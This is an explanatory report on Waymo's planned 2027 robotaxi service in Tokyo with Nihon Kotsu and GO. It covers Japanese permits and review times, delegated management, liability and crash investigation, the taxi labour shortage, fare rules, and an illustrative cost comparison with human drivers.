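MLIT changed the rules for taxi and bus companies in March 2023, just before driverless permits became available. The companies must keep passengers as safe as they would be with a driver. Nihon Kotsu is already a taxi company, so it would probably apply to add automated driving to its existing business. Its application would include MLIT's conditions for the driving system and the commission's permit.

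The company also has to appoint enough safety attendants to take over a driver's duties other than driving, such as helping passengers after a crash. They can work remotely if they have suitable cameras and other equipment. In Eiheiji, the operation supervisor is also the safety attendant. Nihon Kotsu may outsource part of this work to Waymo, but it remains responsible for transporting the passengers.

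The company still needs operation managers, who oversee safety at each taxi depot. A depot for ordinary taxis needs one manager for up to 39 cars and another for every 40 after that, so a depot with 100 cars needs three. MLIT expects driverless cars to take less of the managers' time, but for now it plans to decide the number separately for each company.

### The 12 permits issued so far

By May 2026, Eiheiji, Tokyo's Ōta ward, Kamishihoro, Taki, Hitachi, Matsuyama, Osaka, Kashiwa and Hitachiōta each had one permit, and Shiojiri had two. One other permit covered Tome and Minamisanriku together. The best-documented services differ considerably from a taxi in central Tokyo.

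| Place | Vehicle | Route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eiheiji | Electric carts | Path on a former railway line, shared with pedestrians and cyclists |
| Ōta ward, Tokyo | Shuttle | Fixed route in a development next to Haneda Airport |
| Matsuyama | Bus | Public bus route, from December 2024 |
| Hitachi | Bus with an operation supervisor on board | Mostly a bus-only road on a former railway line |
| Kashiwa | Bus | Ordinary road, with signals sent to the bus by traffic lights |

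Kashiwa's buses probably come closest to a driverless taxi because they share the road with other traffic. They began driverless operation in January 2026, but on a known route and with help from the traffic lights. A Tokyo taxi would have to choose among thousands of routes and find somewhere to stop near each passenger.

The permits show that the legal procedure works, including for public buses, but they are much weaker evidence that a commission will accept a taxi on most streets in several wards. デジタル社会推進会議 also reports that in many of the 13 areas the government has chosen for early commercial services, a person still had to intervene in difficult situations, including station forecourts, right turns at junctions, parked cars and encounters with bicycles. Waymo has far more experience with such situations than the operators of the Japanese trials, but Tokyo's commission has presumably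 had little practice in judging them.

### Review times and what developers want clarified

In June 2024, Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) estimated that reviews and administrative procedures took about 11 months and set a target of two months. It planned to meet the target by moving the process online, publishing the results of earlier reviews if the applicants agreed, and showing applicants what to submit. MLIT's headquarters and the National Police Agency were to lead the reviews for Level 4 cases.

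Whether the approvals take 11 months or two could decide whether Waymo opens in 2027. To have every approval by 31 December, Waymo would have to apply by the end of January 2027 if the process took 11 months, or by the end of October if it took two. Employee trips would have to start earlier, and to begin them in September 2027 after an 11-month review, Waymo would have had to apply in October 2026. Approval may take less time than this, because free trips could skip the taxi-law step and reviews may have become faster since 2024. But the authorities will have more to examine in the first large taxi area than on a bus route.

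Developers worry about the content of the rules as well as the time. They discussed it with officials in May 2026, according to the minutes of the government's regulatory reform council (規制改革推進会議), *地域活性化・人手不足対応ワーキング・グループ（第10回） 議事録* (2026). The software developer TIER IV gave an example from Shiojiri, where drivers near the station turn left and then almost immediately right. The law tells them to keep to the left edge during the first turn, so an automated vehicle has to change lanes twice in a short distance. Local drivers swing straight into the second lane and do not expect the automated vehicle's movements, so TIER IV fears that obeying the rule could cause a crash.

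The company also pointed to the ban on changing lanes when doing so would make another driver brake or swerve suddenly. In heavy traffic, human drivers often count on someone slowing down to let them in. An engineer needs to know how much braking counts as "sudden", but the law doesn't specify a number.

Police officials replied that traffic law applies equally to automated vehicles and everyone else. They offered no exemptions, but since October 2025 they have run a consultation scheme in which developers can ask how the law applies in a particular place. They had answered about 80 queries. In one, a developer asked whether a car could drive over the striped area before a right-turn lane when the queue was too long. The police confirmed that the law does not forbid it.

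This is useful for Waymo, which has to turn Japanese traffic law into precise instructions for its software, but it will not let the company copy every habit of Tokyo's taxi drivers. Where experienced drivers bend a rule to keep traffic moving, the robotaxi may have to wait, which may irritate other drivers. One member of the working group asked for more tolerance, since the police do not punish human drivers for every kilometre per hour over the limit, but the officials kept to equal treatment.

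Turing, a startup that trains a single AI model to do all the driving, was happy with one set of rules. It showed a video of its car driving through Ginza without human intervention and supported the standard of a competent, careful driver who obeys the law. It mainly asked that new rules for AI-based systems not burden developers too much. MLIT spoke mostly about a planned certification for advanced driver assistance, which would not help a robotaxi because those systems still need a person at the wheel.

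Some companies had not heard of the police scheme or doubted that it would answer questions about individual locations. The police promised to publish sample answers and share past cases with developers, including newcomers. They also said they consult prefectural forces to keep interpretations consistent nationwide. This consistency should make it easier for Waymo to expand beyond Tokyo, although each commission will still decide on its own permit.

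Parliament passed a law in 2026 on local transport in areas that have too little of it. Judging by the summary from デジタル社会推進会議, the law encourages schools, hospitals and transport companies to share vehicles and data, and does not change the three approvals a driverless taxi needs.

Waymo did not mention submitting an application when it announced the Tokyo service in September. It may already have applied, since MLIT plans to publish results only for completed reviews.

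## Who is responsible for a taxi with no driver

If a robotaxi injures somebody in Tokyo, the victim can normally claim compensation from Nihon Kotsu, even if an error in Waymo's software caused the crash. Japanese law treats the taxi company as the carrier no matter who runs the cars, and MLIT has written rules for taxi companies that hand daily management to a technology company. Crash investigation is the weaker part of the system. In 2025 it still depended on the voluntary cooperation of the people and companies involved, and it is unclear whether parliament had changed this by late 2026.

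### How the three companies divide the work

Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027 with Nihon Kotsu* describes the division of work only in general terms. Waymo contributes its driving technology, GO its app and users, and Nihon Kotsu its experience of running taxis. The Chinese news site Huanqiu gives more detail in *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (2026). Waymo also supplies the operating infrastructure and fleet management software. Nihon Kotsu handles daily operation, the depots and support for local users, while GO leads service design and deals with taxi operators.

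Some of this is already in place. According to Waymo (2025), Nihon Kotsu had set up a depot for Waymo's cars by April 2025, and Waymo had held training sessions with the company.

It is less clear who will monitor the cars remotely. That job could be part of Nihon Kotsu's daily operation or of Waymo's operating infrastructure, and the answer affects who should hold the permit for driverless operation. The partners have not disclosed who will hold it. Nihon Kotsu could hold it alongside the approval under taxi law, with Waymo as its supplier. If Waymo instead held the permit and managed the cars on Nihon Kotsu's behalf, the companies would need MLIT's permission to delegate the management, on top of the three approvals.

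MLIT has prepared for the second arrangement. In its June 2024 roadmap, the ministry expected robotaxis in 2026 and planned to let companies with expertise in automated driving run them together with a taxi company, without needing their own taxi licence. This would suit Waymo, which has remote staff and procedures from its American service. But Huanqiu reports a division of work with Nihon Kotsu in charge of daily operation, which makes the first arrangement slightly more likely.

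GO's responsibilities may grow too. A driverless taxi has no driver to take payment, so MLIT expects booking apps to become indispensable. The fees these apps charge fall under travel agency law, not the taxi fare rules. In May 2025, MLIT's working group planned to look at whether the fare rules should cover fees that passengers can't easily tell apart from the fare.

### Why a taxi company stays in charge

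A taxi company has to set its fares and conditions of carriage, accept passengers, look after them and manage the safety of its operations. According to MLIT's slides on delegation, all of these duties remain when a taxi has no driver. The public safety commission's permit covers driving on public roads, so a company with only this permit could run empty cars in Tokyo but could not sell taxi rides.

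The passenger transport regulations also require the carrier to instruct and supervise its employees so that they work safely. This is straightforward for an ordinary taxi because the driver is usually an employee. If Waymo's staff watched the cars, however, Nihon Kotsu would have no employment contract with those staff through which to supervise them.

MLIT keeps the taxi company primarily responsible to the authorities and to passengers, and requires the contractor to report to the company. If someone breaks the rules, the ministry can take cars out of use, or suspend or revoke the taxi company's licence or the permission to delegate. Nihon Kotsu would therefore risk its own business if it left the cars to a careless contractor.

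The drawback is that a taxi company is responsible for a driving system it did not write and probably can't inspect. The company can check whether Waymo's staff turned up for a shift much more easily than whether Waymo's latest software handles cyclists properly.

### The 2025 notice on delegating management

On 31 March 2025, MLIT (国土交通省) issued its notice on delegating the management of driverless passenger services. Two months later, it published the outline on which the notice was based in the working group's interim report. A contractor must hold the permit for driverless operation or be named in the permit holder's operation plan. It must also be able to manage the cars as safely as the taxi company could. Waymo could meet the first condition by obtaining the permit itself or by having Nihon Kotsu name it in the plan.

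The two companies then have to work together as follows:

| Situation | What the contractor does | What the taxi company does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the service starts | Agrees the operation plan and manual | Agrees them too, and advises the contractor's staff on their duties |
| Start of a shift | Presents its safety attendants for roll call | Conducts the roll call |
| Every day | Reports on the work it has done | Receives the report |
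| Urgent safety matter | Follows the taxi company's instructions | Gives the instructions |
| Crash or breakdown | Calls the police and fire service and informs the taxi company | Decides with the contractor how the passengers will continue |
| Anything the plan and manual don't cover | Consults the taxi company | Decides with the contractor what to do |

Japanese taxi companies routinely hold a roll call before a driver takes a car out, to check that the driver is sober, well and rested. It makes sense to keep this practice for remote safety attendants, who could also endanger passengers if they were drunk or exhausted.

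The main practical question is how much the contractor may decide alone. Under the older rules, it could do only "routine work", such as opening the doors or responding immediately after a crash, and had to leave all other judgements to the taxi company, but nobody had defined where routine work ended. If Waymo had needed Nihon Kotsu's consent for every unusual event in a fleet of 100 cars, the service could have been very slow.

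MLIT's solution was to let the companies make many decisions in advance. If the plan or manual specifies what the contractor should do in a situation, following those instructions counts as routine work, as long as this is reasonable under taxi law. In an example from the ministry's slides, the plan permits driverless operation only when no snow is falling, so if it starts to snow, the contractor can stop the cars without asking the taxi company.

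Waymo and Nihon Kotsu could write similar rules for heavy rain, a flooded underpass or a passenger who will not wake up at the end of a trip. A detailed manual would leave Waymo free to act quickly most of the time. However, the companies cannot agree to treat certain tasks as routine, though the outline does not list those tasks. Nihon Kotsu would still need someone with the authority to make decisions at any hour, since the service is to run day and night.

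The outline also covers claims for damages. The taxi company is liable to its passengers under the contract of carriage, but it may recover the money from a contractor that caused the loss. If the taxi company and the contractor are both liable in tort to crash victims, the delegation contract must make the contractor jointly liable. A victim could then claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies would settle their shares between themselves. MLIT's earlier slides do not include the joint liability clause, so the ministry seems to have added it while preparing the notice.

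### Safety attendants and operations managers

Safety attendants, who do a taxi driver's work apart from the driving, must stop the operation immediately if they see a risk of a serious accident, and report to the taxi company. The company must tell them what weather to expect and order them to stop the service when conditions become dangerous.

The operation supervisor's duties under traffic law are mainly to the police, the emergency services and other road users, while the attendant looks after the passengers. One person can do both jobs, as in Eiheiji, but this could be difficult after a crash in Tokyo, when the same person might have to call an ambulance, answer a police officer and calm a frightened passenger while watching other cars. Waymo and Nihon Kotsu would probably want at least two people available in such cases.

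Under the ordinary staffing rule, 100 robotaxis at a single depot would also need three operations managers. Splitting the fleet among four depots of 25 cars would raise the number to four, because every depot needs at least one.

How much work a driverless service would save these managers depends on how it is run. If one attendant watched 20 cars, the managers of a 100-car fleet would check five attendants at the start of a shift instead of 100 drivers. But they might also have new work, such as reading the contractor's reports and discussing events that the manual does not cover. The more often the system needed human help, the more of their time it would take.

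This is why MLIT's working group preferred a case-by-case review to a new ratio. Nihon Kotsu might be able to run 100 robotaxis with one or two managers, but it would have to convince the ministry first.

### Who pays when somebody is hurt

Under Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act (自動車損害賠償保障法), whoever puts a car into operation for their own purposes is liable for deaths and injuries in road accidents. This generally means the party that controls the car's operation and benefits from it. The victim does not have to prove that this party was careless.

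In April 2025 an expert panel working for MLIT applied this test to robotaxis. The panel's conclusions would normally work out like this in Tokyo:

| Party | Liable under the Act? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi company (Nihon Kotsu) | Yes | It has the right to use the cars, directs their operation and earns money from the trips |
| Contractor (perhaps Waymo) | Normally not | It works within the taxi company's instructions, much as an employed driver does |
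| Passenger | Never | A passenger has a right to a ride, not control of the car |
| Booking app (GO) | No | It arranges the car but does not control it |

A passenger who presses a stop button does not become liable, because the button only sends a stop request to the automated system. A contractor could become liable if it used a car for its own purposes without permission. Even then, the taxi company would probably remain liable, because the car would still look like one of its taxis to outsiders.

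The panel built on a 2018 study that recommended keeping the existing rules while automated and human-driven cars share the roads. The study argued that car owners and transport companies would still control and benefit from automated cars, and that the rules helped victims get compensation quickly. A person hit by a taxi can usually see which company's taxi it was, but finding out whether a sensor, a map or a remote attendant caused the crash could take years.

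The comparison between a contractor and a driver is less convincing for Waymo than it would be for a local company hired to monitor the cars remotely. Unlike a taxi driver, Waymo designs the car's driving system and can change it overnight with a software update. Waymo may also take a large share of the fares, although the partners have not published their terms. Courts do not have to follow the panel, and a judge might decide that Waymo had enough control and benefit to be liable as well. Waymo could also be liable under the ordinary tort rules of the Civil Code if its own carelessness caused an injury.

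The taxi company can escape liability only by proving all three of the following:

1. The company and any driver took proper care in operating the car.
2. The victim, or a third party other than the driver, was at fault.
3. The car had no structural defect or malfunction.

To meet the first condition when there is no driver, the taxi company has to make sure that the contractor updates the software, the maps and other outside data, repairs the cars and checks the remote monitoring equipment. It no longer has to show that someone watched the road and braked in time. If the contractor neglects any of its tasks, the taxi company has failed to take proper care, so Nihon Kotsu could lose its defence if Waymo missed an update.

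Bad data could also keep the third condition from being met. The panel expects an automated car to drive safely even if its outside data are wrong or it loses its connection, and a car that can't may be defective. Suppose a Tokyo street has become one-way, but the robotaxi's map still shows traffic in both directions. Nihon Kotsu might be at fault for the old map, and the car might be defective because it did not notice the new signs.

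Meeting MLIT's safety standards does not prove that a car has no defect. In 1973 the Tokyo High Court held that defects could include faults an owner could not find in everyday inspections, but not faults that nobody could have detected in advance with the engineering knowledge of the time. Nihon Kotsu would thus carry the risk of most software bugs, including ones that only Waymo could have found. Together, the three conditions leave the company very little chance of avoiding a claim, except perhaps when somebody else plainly caused the crash and the robotaxi worked as it should.

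### Recovering the money from Toyota or Waymo

After paying the victim, Nihon Kotsu's insurers can try to recover the money from the company that caused the crash. If Waymo managed the cars badly, Nihon Kotsu could also use its right to recover losses from Waymo as its contractor.

A claim over a defective car would fall under Japan's Product Liability Act. Toyota builds the bZ4X and installs Waymo's hardware in it, so Toyota would be the obvious defendant if a bracket came loose or a brake failed. Liability for software is less clear. The Act covers manufactured goods, which can include a car with faulty software, but the fault generally has to be present when the manufacturer delivers the car. If Waymo introduced the fault in a later update, the insurer would probably have a better case against Waymo for negligence or breach of contract. The European Union has avoided part of this problem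 by extending its product liability rules to software, including AI systems.

The insurer would need evidence whichever company it pursued. Waymo's logs might show that the car classified a cyclist as a sign or that a sensor stopped working half a second before the impact. An outsider could hardly prove either without the logs. In April 2025 carmakers and insurers were still setting up a system for sharing recorded data after crashes involving Level 3 cars. The panel wanted the same cooperation for Level 4, but Waymo would have an interest in limiting what it handed over, since the data could help an insurer sue it.

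The partners could solve much of this in their contracts. Nihon Kotsu could insist on access to the logs after every crash and on a fixed formula for sharing the costs. The partners have not published any such terms.

### Who investigates a crash

Japan gave the job of safety investigation to a committee at the Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis (ITARDA), a private foundation. A safety investigator tries to prevent the next crash rather than settle who should pay, which is the insurer's concern, and it helps if witnesses can speak without worrying about blame.

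ITARDA has relevant expertise but no legal power to make anyone answer questions or hand over evidence. By May 2025 its committee had investigated one crash with an automated vehicle. Investigators have been unable to fully question everyone involved, including victims. This limit may be tolerable for a slow shuttle on a fixed route, with few witnesses and simple equipment. It would be a serious problem with a Waymo, because much of the evidence would be in data that only the developer can easily read.

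The working group therefore wanted an independent body with legal powers, modeled on the Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigates aircraft, railway and shipping accidents. The board is attached to MLIT but works independently of it. It can demand reports and physical evidence, and can make recommendations to the transport minister. It keeps its inquiries separate from any attempt to assign blame.

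Under the plan, the board would investigate automated vehicles at Level 3 and above, including those outside the taxi and bus trade. It would look into crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and crashes that could easily have done so, such as a car overturning or catching fire. It would also investigate some incidents without a crash, if the car broke a traffic rule in a way that often leads to deaths, such as a robotaxi running a red light at an empty junction. This is a sensible addition, since Waymo's failures at closed lanes in the United States showed that a car can drive dangerously without hurting anyone.

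MLIT would collect and publish information on minor crashes and near misses, although it did not want the reporting to overburden companies. This information could be valuable in Tokyo, where a small fleet might go a year without a serious crash.

Getting evidence from a foreign developer would still be awkward. The working group proposed going through the developer's Japanese partners, such as the taxi company, the importer or a domestic carmaker. After a crash in Tokyo, the board could ask Nihon Kotsu to obtain logs and statements from Waymo, or it might go through Toyota if the car was a bZ4X. This would work well if Waymo cooperated. If it did not, the board could put pressure on Nihon Kotsu, which might not have the data. The working group recognised that the method needed more thought and called for a clear policy. It would help if Waymo held the driverless permit itself, because the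 authorities could then put pressure on the company directly.

Countries were still negotiating through the UN what data an automated car must record, and MLIT considered adopting national requirements before the talks concluded if investigators identified data they needed. The board would also have to hire specialists and buy equipment to analyse the recordings. It could pay universities or ask the manufacturer to help, though a company that helps interpret its own data may influence the result.

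The American equivalent, the National Transportation Safety Board, has long worked with such companies. It can make them parties to an investigation, which gives it access to their expertise. According to a survey the consultancy Deloitte prepared for MLIT, the American board had about 446 full-time staff and a budget of roughly $145 million for all its work. Japan would not need anything on that scale for 100 taxis, but its own board, which is used to ships and trains, may not have the skills to read the logs of even one complicated crash.

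MLIT aimed to settle the board's role within a year of June 2024, and the working group finished its proposals on time. It is unclear whether parliament had turned them into law by late 2026. If the new powers are not in force when the Tokyo service opens, ITARDA will still rely on voluntary cooperation, while the police investigate possible offences separately.

### An example: a cyclist in Minato ward

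Suppose Waymo holds the driverless permit and manages the cars for Nihon Kotsu. At 11 pm, a robotaxi with one passenger turns left into a side street in Minato ward and hits a cyclist riding without a light. The cyclist breaks a leg. Waymo had a software update ready that detects unlit bicycles better, but the staff in Tokyo had put off installing it for a week.

After a crash, the car stops. The remote operation supervisor calls the fire service for an ambulance, reports the crash to the police and sends somebody to the scene. A safety attendant speaks to the passenger through the car's intercom. Waymo also informs Nihon Kotsu, and the two companies agree to send an ordinary taxi for the passenger.

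The local police chief may temporarily suspend the driverless permit. If Waymo has broken the law, the public safety commission can order it to correct the problem. Under Osaka's standards, the operator may have to keep its cars off the road until it fixes the problem. Osaka normally reserves suspension or revocation for operators that disobey an order, but the commission can impose either penalty immediately in serious cases, such as when an operator keeps breaking the rules and ignores warnings. Tokyo's commission may use different standards.

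The cyclist claims compensation from Nihon Kotsu. The company can show that the cyclist was partly at fault, but its contractor had neglected the update, so it can't show that it took proper care and has to pay. If the cyclist's medical bills, lost wages and other losses come to ¥5 million and a court puts 20% of the blame on the cyclist, Nihon Kotsu owes ¥4 million. Compulsory insurance pays up to ¥1.2 million for an injury with no lasting disability, so the company's additional insurance has to cover at least ¥2.8 million.

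The cyclist could instead claim the ¥4 million from Waymo in tort, but would have to prove that Waymo had been careless. It is easier to claim from Nihon Kotsu and let its insurer pursue Waymo. The insurer would need to know when the update was ready, why the staff delayed it and whether the new software would have detected the bicycle in time. Waymo could probably answer the last question by rerunning the crash in its simulator, but the insurer might not trust the result. Any claim for the damaged bicycle would be separate, because the Automobile Liability Security Act does not cover property.

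Nihon Kotsu would also report the crash to MLIT. Under the working group's plan, the ministry would pass the report to the Transport Safety Board, which would probably treat a broken leg as a serious injury and open an inquiry. The board's investigators could demand the remote monitoring records from Nihon Kotsu, request Waymo's logs through the taxi company and look for security cameras near the junction. Without the new powers, ITARDA would have to rely on voluntary cooperation, and the cyclist might well refuse while still arguing with the insurer over who was to blame.

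## Tokyo's taxi trade and the other companies planning robotaxis

Central Tokyo has more taxis than people to drive them. On an average day in the year to March 2026, about 30% of its company taxis stood idle. The 100 or so robotaxis that Waymo and its partners eventually want would handle less than 1% of the area's taxi trips, so they would barely ease the shortage or threaten drivers' jobs. They would cost passengers about the same as other taxis, because the government keeps fares within a narrow range. Whether a taxi company would want a much larger fleet depends heavily on how many cars one remote supervisor can watch. Several other companies are working on robotaxis in Japan, and Waymo's closest rival in Tokyo has formed nearly the same kind of partnership.

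### More cars than drivers

*東京のタクシー2026* (2026), the yearbook of the Tokyo taxi association (東京ハイヤー・タクシー協会), counts 307 companies with 26,747 taxis in central Tokyo, defined for taxis as the 23 wards and the neighbouring cities of Musashino and Mitaka. Owner-drivers have another 8,907 taxis across all of Tokyo. *TAXI TODAY in Japan 2026* (2026), the handbook of the national taxi federation (全タク連), gives national totals of 167,404 company taxis and 25,009 owner-driver taxis in March 2025.

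The number of taxi drivers fell sharply during the pandemic and has only partly recovered. Tokyo had 71,461 registered company drivers in March 2017, 61,069 in March 2023 and 66,733 in March 2026, so it has regained just over half of what it lost. The number of owner-drivers is still falling. Nationally, taxi companies had nearly 382,000 drivers at the peak in the 2000s, almost 262,000 in March 2020, about 215,000 in March 2023 and 224,428 in March 2025.

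According to the association's operating figures, about 20,300 company taxis were working in central Tokyo on an average day in the year to March 2017. In the year to March 2026 there were 17,550, and another 7,700 stood idle. Some of the idle cars must have been under repair, but the main reason is probably a lack of drivers. Tokyo taxi companies already have plenty of cars, so a robotaxi would be useful to them because it needs no driver.

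### Drivers' ages and pay

Taxi drivers in Tokyo are 55.6 years old on average, compared with 63.3 nationally, according to 国土交通省 (MLIT). The federation cites a lower national average of 56.8 from a labour ministry pay survey, which may cover fewer of the small rural companies. A large share of today's drivers will reach retirement age within 10 or 15 years, though taxi driving is one of the few jobs in which people routinely work past 70.

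Taxi drivers earn an average of about ¥4.5 million a year, according to the pay survey, compared with ¥5.5 million in manufacturing and ¥5.9 million in construction. Drivers in their early twenties earn ¥4.8 million, more than people of that age in any of the five industries the federation uses for comparison, because their commission depends on fares, not seniority. Drivers in their fifties earn roughly the same as those in their twenties, while factory workers' pay rises by more than three quarters by their fifties.

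*おかげさまで114年目 タクシーは「進化」し続けます！* (2026), a presentation by 東京ハイヤー・タクシー協会 to a government consumer panel, puts drivers' pay ¥1.42 million a year below the average for all industries and their working hours about 40 a month above it. The association was arguing for higher fares, so it had a reason to stress the gap, but the long hours help to explain why recruitment is difficult.

The government has also made it easier to become a driver. Since December 2022, people can qualify from the age of 19 instead of 21 if they take an extra course. In February 2024 the government abolished a geography test that half the candidates failed and that satellite navigation had made much less useful. In September 2025 it cut the minimum training for the licence from six days to three. These measures and the higher fares since 2022 probably both helped the recovery, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

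### When people can't find a taxi

The shortage comes and goes during the week. In March 2024, MLIT used data from booking apps to estimate how many more cars central Tokyo needed at its worst times:

| Time | Missing cars |
| --- | --- |
| Monday to Friday, 7–11 am | 1,780 |
| Friday and Saturday, 4–8 pm | 1,100 |
| Saturday, midnight–5 am | 2,540 |
| Sunday, 10 am–2 pm | 270 |

If all 100 robotaxis had been working, they would have filled about 4% of the gap on Saturday nights and more than a third of the gap on Sundays. The estimates cover the zone as a whole, so they do not show whether people wait longer in, for example, Kōtō than in Shibuya. Such differences matter because Waymo could do more good with 100 cars in one badly served district than across seven wards.

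The gaps have probably narrowed since then. MLIT tracks the share of taxi requests made through apps that are matched with a car, and by 2025 this share was higher than in 2023 in about 90% of time slots. Taxi companies in big cities have also moved some shifts, so that a car may work from 4 pm to 10 the next morning and cover the morning commute. Even so, about 55% of respondents to the Tokyo association's summer 2025 survey had at some point felt that there were too few taxis. Drivers handed out many of the questionnaires, so the survey would have missed people who had given up on taxis.

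### Ride-sharing run by taxi companies

In many countries, Uber and similar companies let people carry passengers in their own cars. Japan generally prohibits this, but in March 2024 it created a restricted version to cover the shortage. A taxi company recruits ordinary motorists, manages them and takes responsibility for the trips. These drivers may carry passengers only where and when app data or other evidence shows too few taxis. Tokyo began in April 2024, and by April 2026 the scheme had spread to 149 areas, with 1,009 taxi companies and 10,964 cars. Municipalities and non-profit groups run a separate scheme with about 6,300 cars, mostly in places that buses and taxis can't serve.

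These drivers can work for a few hours on a Friday evening and stay home on a quiet Tuesday, which makes them a cheap way to cover short peaks in demand. A robotaxi costs almost as much when it is parked as when it is busy, so its owner will want it on the road all day, including the hours when Tokyo already has enough taxis. Robotaxis are therefore an imperfect substitute for these drivers. They would help most at night, when fewer drivers are willing to work.

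### Why the robotaxi will cost about the same as a taxi

The latest taxi fare rise in central Tokyo averages 10.14%, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Taxi Fares to Rise by 10 Pct from Late April* (2026). Since 20 April, an ordinary taxi has cost up to ¥500 for the first kilometre and ¥100 for every 232 metres after that, plus a time charge in slow traffic. The fare for an average 4.6 km trip rose from about ¥1,900 to ¥2,100.

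Each company chooses a fare within an official range, and nearly all choose the highest. The lowest permitted fare would bring the average trip down only to about ¥1,980. Companies may not go below it, because the law treats central Tokyo as an area at risk of having too many taxis. Waymo and Nihon Kotsu therefore could not launch with half-price rides. 石井 reported that the robotaxi's fares would stay as they are now, which the rules more or less require.

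A company that uses an app to fix the fare before the trip can raise that fare by up to 20% and can also vary the pick-up charge with demand. A robotaxi with the same basic fare as any other taxi could therefore cost noticeably more when demand is high, such as on a rainy Friday evening.

MLIT reviews the range when companies with at least half of the area's company taxis ask it to. It calculates the costs of a sample of companies, adds a permitted profit and sets fares to cover the total. About 7 percentage points of the latest 10.14% rise were for drivers' pay and working conditions, and ministers responsible for prices promised to monitor whether the money reached drivers. In the minutes of the consumer panel that examined the rise, 消費者委員会's *公共料金等専門調査会 第91回議事録* (2026), a member said fares had gone up about 25% over two rises since 2022, and an official replied that it was a little over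 15%. The two increases, 14.24% and 10.14%, compound to almost 26%, so the member was right.

Under this system, robotaxi passengers would pay a fare that MLIT had calculated to cover a driver's wages, even though the car has no driver. If automation made the trip cheaper to provide, Waymo and Nihon Kotsu would keep the savings until MLIT changed the formula or enough robotaxis entered the sample to lower the average cost.

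The same law limits the number of taxis. Japan let companies expand freely from 2002, and the national fleet grew by 7%. Passenger numbers did not keep up, drivers' earnings fell, and the government tightened the rules again. A company in central Tokyo now needs approval to enlarge its fleet. Nihon Kotsu could probably avoid needing approval by replacing idle taxis with robotaxis, which would keep its fleet the same size. The partners have not said whether the 100 cars would replace existing taxis or add to them.

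### Booking by app, and GO's place in it

MLIT told the consumer panel that only 20% to 30% of taxi rides in Tokyo begin with an app, although passengers can book more than 90% of the cars that way. The taxi association estimates the share at 20% to 25%, with more than half at some companies. Most other passengers wave down a passing taxi, go to a rank or telephone. A robotaxi that takes only app bookings would be unavailable to them.

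GO grew out of Nihon Kotsu's taxi app, which merged with a rival from the internet company DeNA in 2020. It already connects many passengers with taxis from many companies, so Waymo can reach them through GO from the first day instead of persuading them to install an unfamiliar app. GO can also offer an ordinary taxi when no robotaxi is nearby or the destination is outside the service area, which should make a small fleet much less frustrating to use.

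The arrangement could later become awkward for GO. Passengers will be able to book the same cars in Waymo's app, and those who like the service may book there instead. Other taxi companies that use GO might also object if it steered customers towards a competitor's robotaxis.

As of May 2025, Japan's transport ministry (国土交通省) had not decided whether to bring some app fees under the fare rules. Passengers can avoid these fees by hailing an ordinary taxi on the street, but if a car can only be booked by app, the fee is in practice part of the fare. A fee of ¥100 would add nearly 5% to the price of an average trip, about as much as the difference between the highest and lowest permitted fares. There is a reasonable case for regulating such a fee, or at least for showing it together with the fare. However, competition between the GO and Waymo apps might keep fees down anyway, and a cap could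 discourage investment in booking services.

Taxi companies also pay the apps. MLIT asked three of them and estimated that these payments make up about 1.7% of a company's costs.

Panel members also worried about people who can't use apps. Ichirō Kawanabe, president of the Tokyo taxi association, explained that companies pay to run a telephone centre as well as an app, and would save money by closing the telephone lines. A robotaxi fleet would add to the pressure to close them. Nihon Kotsu could let telephone staff book a robotaxi for a caller, but the passenger would still have to find the right car and get in without a driver's help.

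### How much 100 cars would add

A fleet of 100 robotaxis would equal 0.37% of central Tokyo's company taxis. If each were as busy as an ordinary taxi, which makes 25.3 trips on a working day, the fleet would make about 2,530 trips a day.

The number of trips may be lower, based on Waymo's American figures. If its 4,488 recalled cars made half a million trips a week, each averaged about 16 a day, so 100 cars in Tokyo would make around 1,600 trips a day. This estimate may be too low, since half a million is a minimum and some of the recalled cars were probably not in service.

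| | 16 trips per car | 25.3 trips per car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robotaxi trips per day | 1,600 | 2,530 |
| Share of central Tokyo's company taxi trips | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Share of app bookings | 1.2–1.8% | 1.9–2.8% |

Company taxis in central Tokyo make about 444,000 trips a day, so most passengers would never notice the new fleet. Regular app users in the neighbourhoods it served might see it fairly often, particularly if Waymo concentrated its cars in two or three wards.

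### What it would take to beat a human driver on cost

The federation puts wages at 64.2% of taxi companies' sales, while none of the other industries it compares exceeds 42%. Driverless cars could reduce this expense, but the government's digital society council (デジタル社会推進会議) wrote in July 2026 that automated driving still cost more than human driving. Many of the 13 areas chosen for early commercial services reported higher costs for vehicles, systems and staff, and depended on subsidies. Most Japanese trials are small and many use buses, so Waymo's costs could be quite different, but it has not published them for Tokyo.

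Figures from the fare review suggest that a taxi driver costs about ¥5.7 million a year, including social insurance. MLIT's sample of 30 companies had 2,797 taxis. Under the new fares, MLIT expected them to take in ¥54.05 billion a year, just enough to cover costs and the permitted profit, according to 消費者委員会. That is ¥19.3 million per taxi. Driver costs are about 63% of fare income, or ¥12.2 million per taxi, and the sample had 2.1 drivers per taxi.

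Suppose a robotaxi earns the same ¥19.3 million and has the same other costs as an ordinary taxi. It saves ¥12.2 million on drivers, and everything that automation adds has to cost less than that. The figures below are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- The extra hardware costs either ¥30 million or ¥10 million per car and lasts five years. (An ordinary taxi costs about ¥3.6 million in total.)
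- One remote supervisor watches either 3 or 20 cars around the clock. Each supervisor costs ¥6 million a year.
- Staff who clean, charge and rescue the cars cost ¥2 million per car.
- Waymo's fee and the data connection cost ¥3 million per car.

| ¥ million per car per year | 3 cars per supervisor, ¥30m hardware | 3 cars, ¥10m hardware | 20 cars, ¥30m hardware | 20 cars, ¥10m hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
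| Hardware | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Supervisors | 8.6 | 8.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Other staff | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fee and data | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total added | 19.6 | 15.6 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Compared with a driver | 7.4 dearer | 3.4 dearer | 0.1 dearer | 3.9 cheaper |

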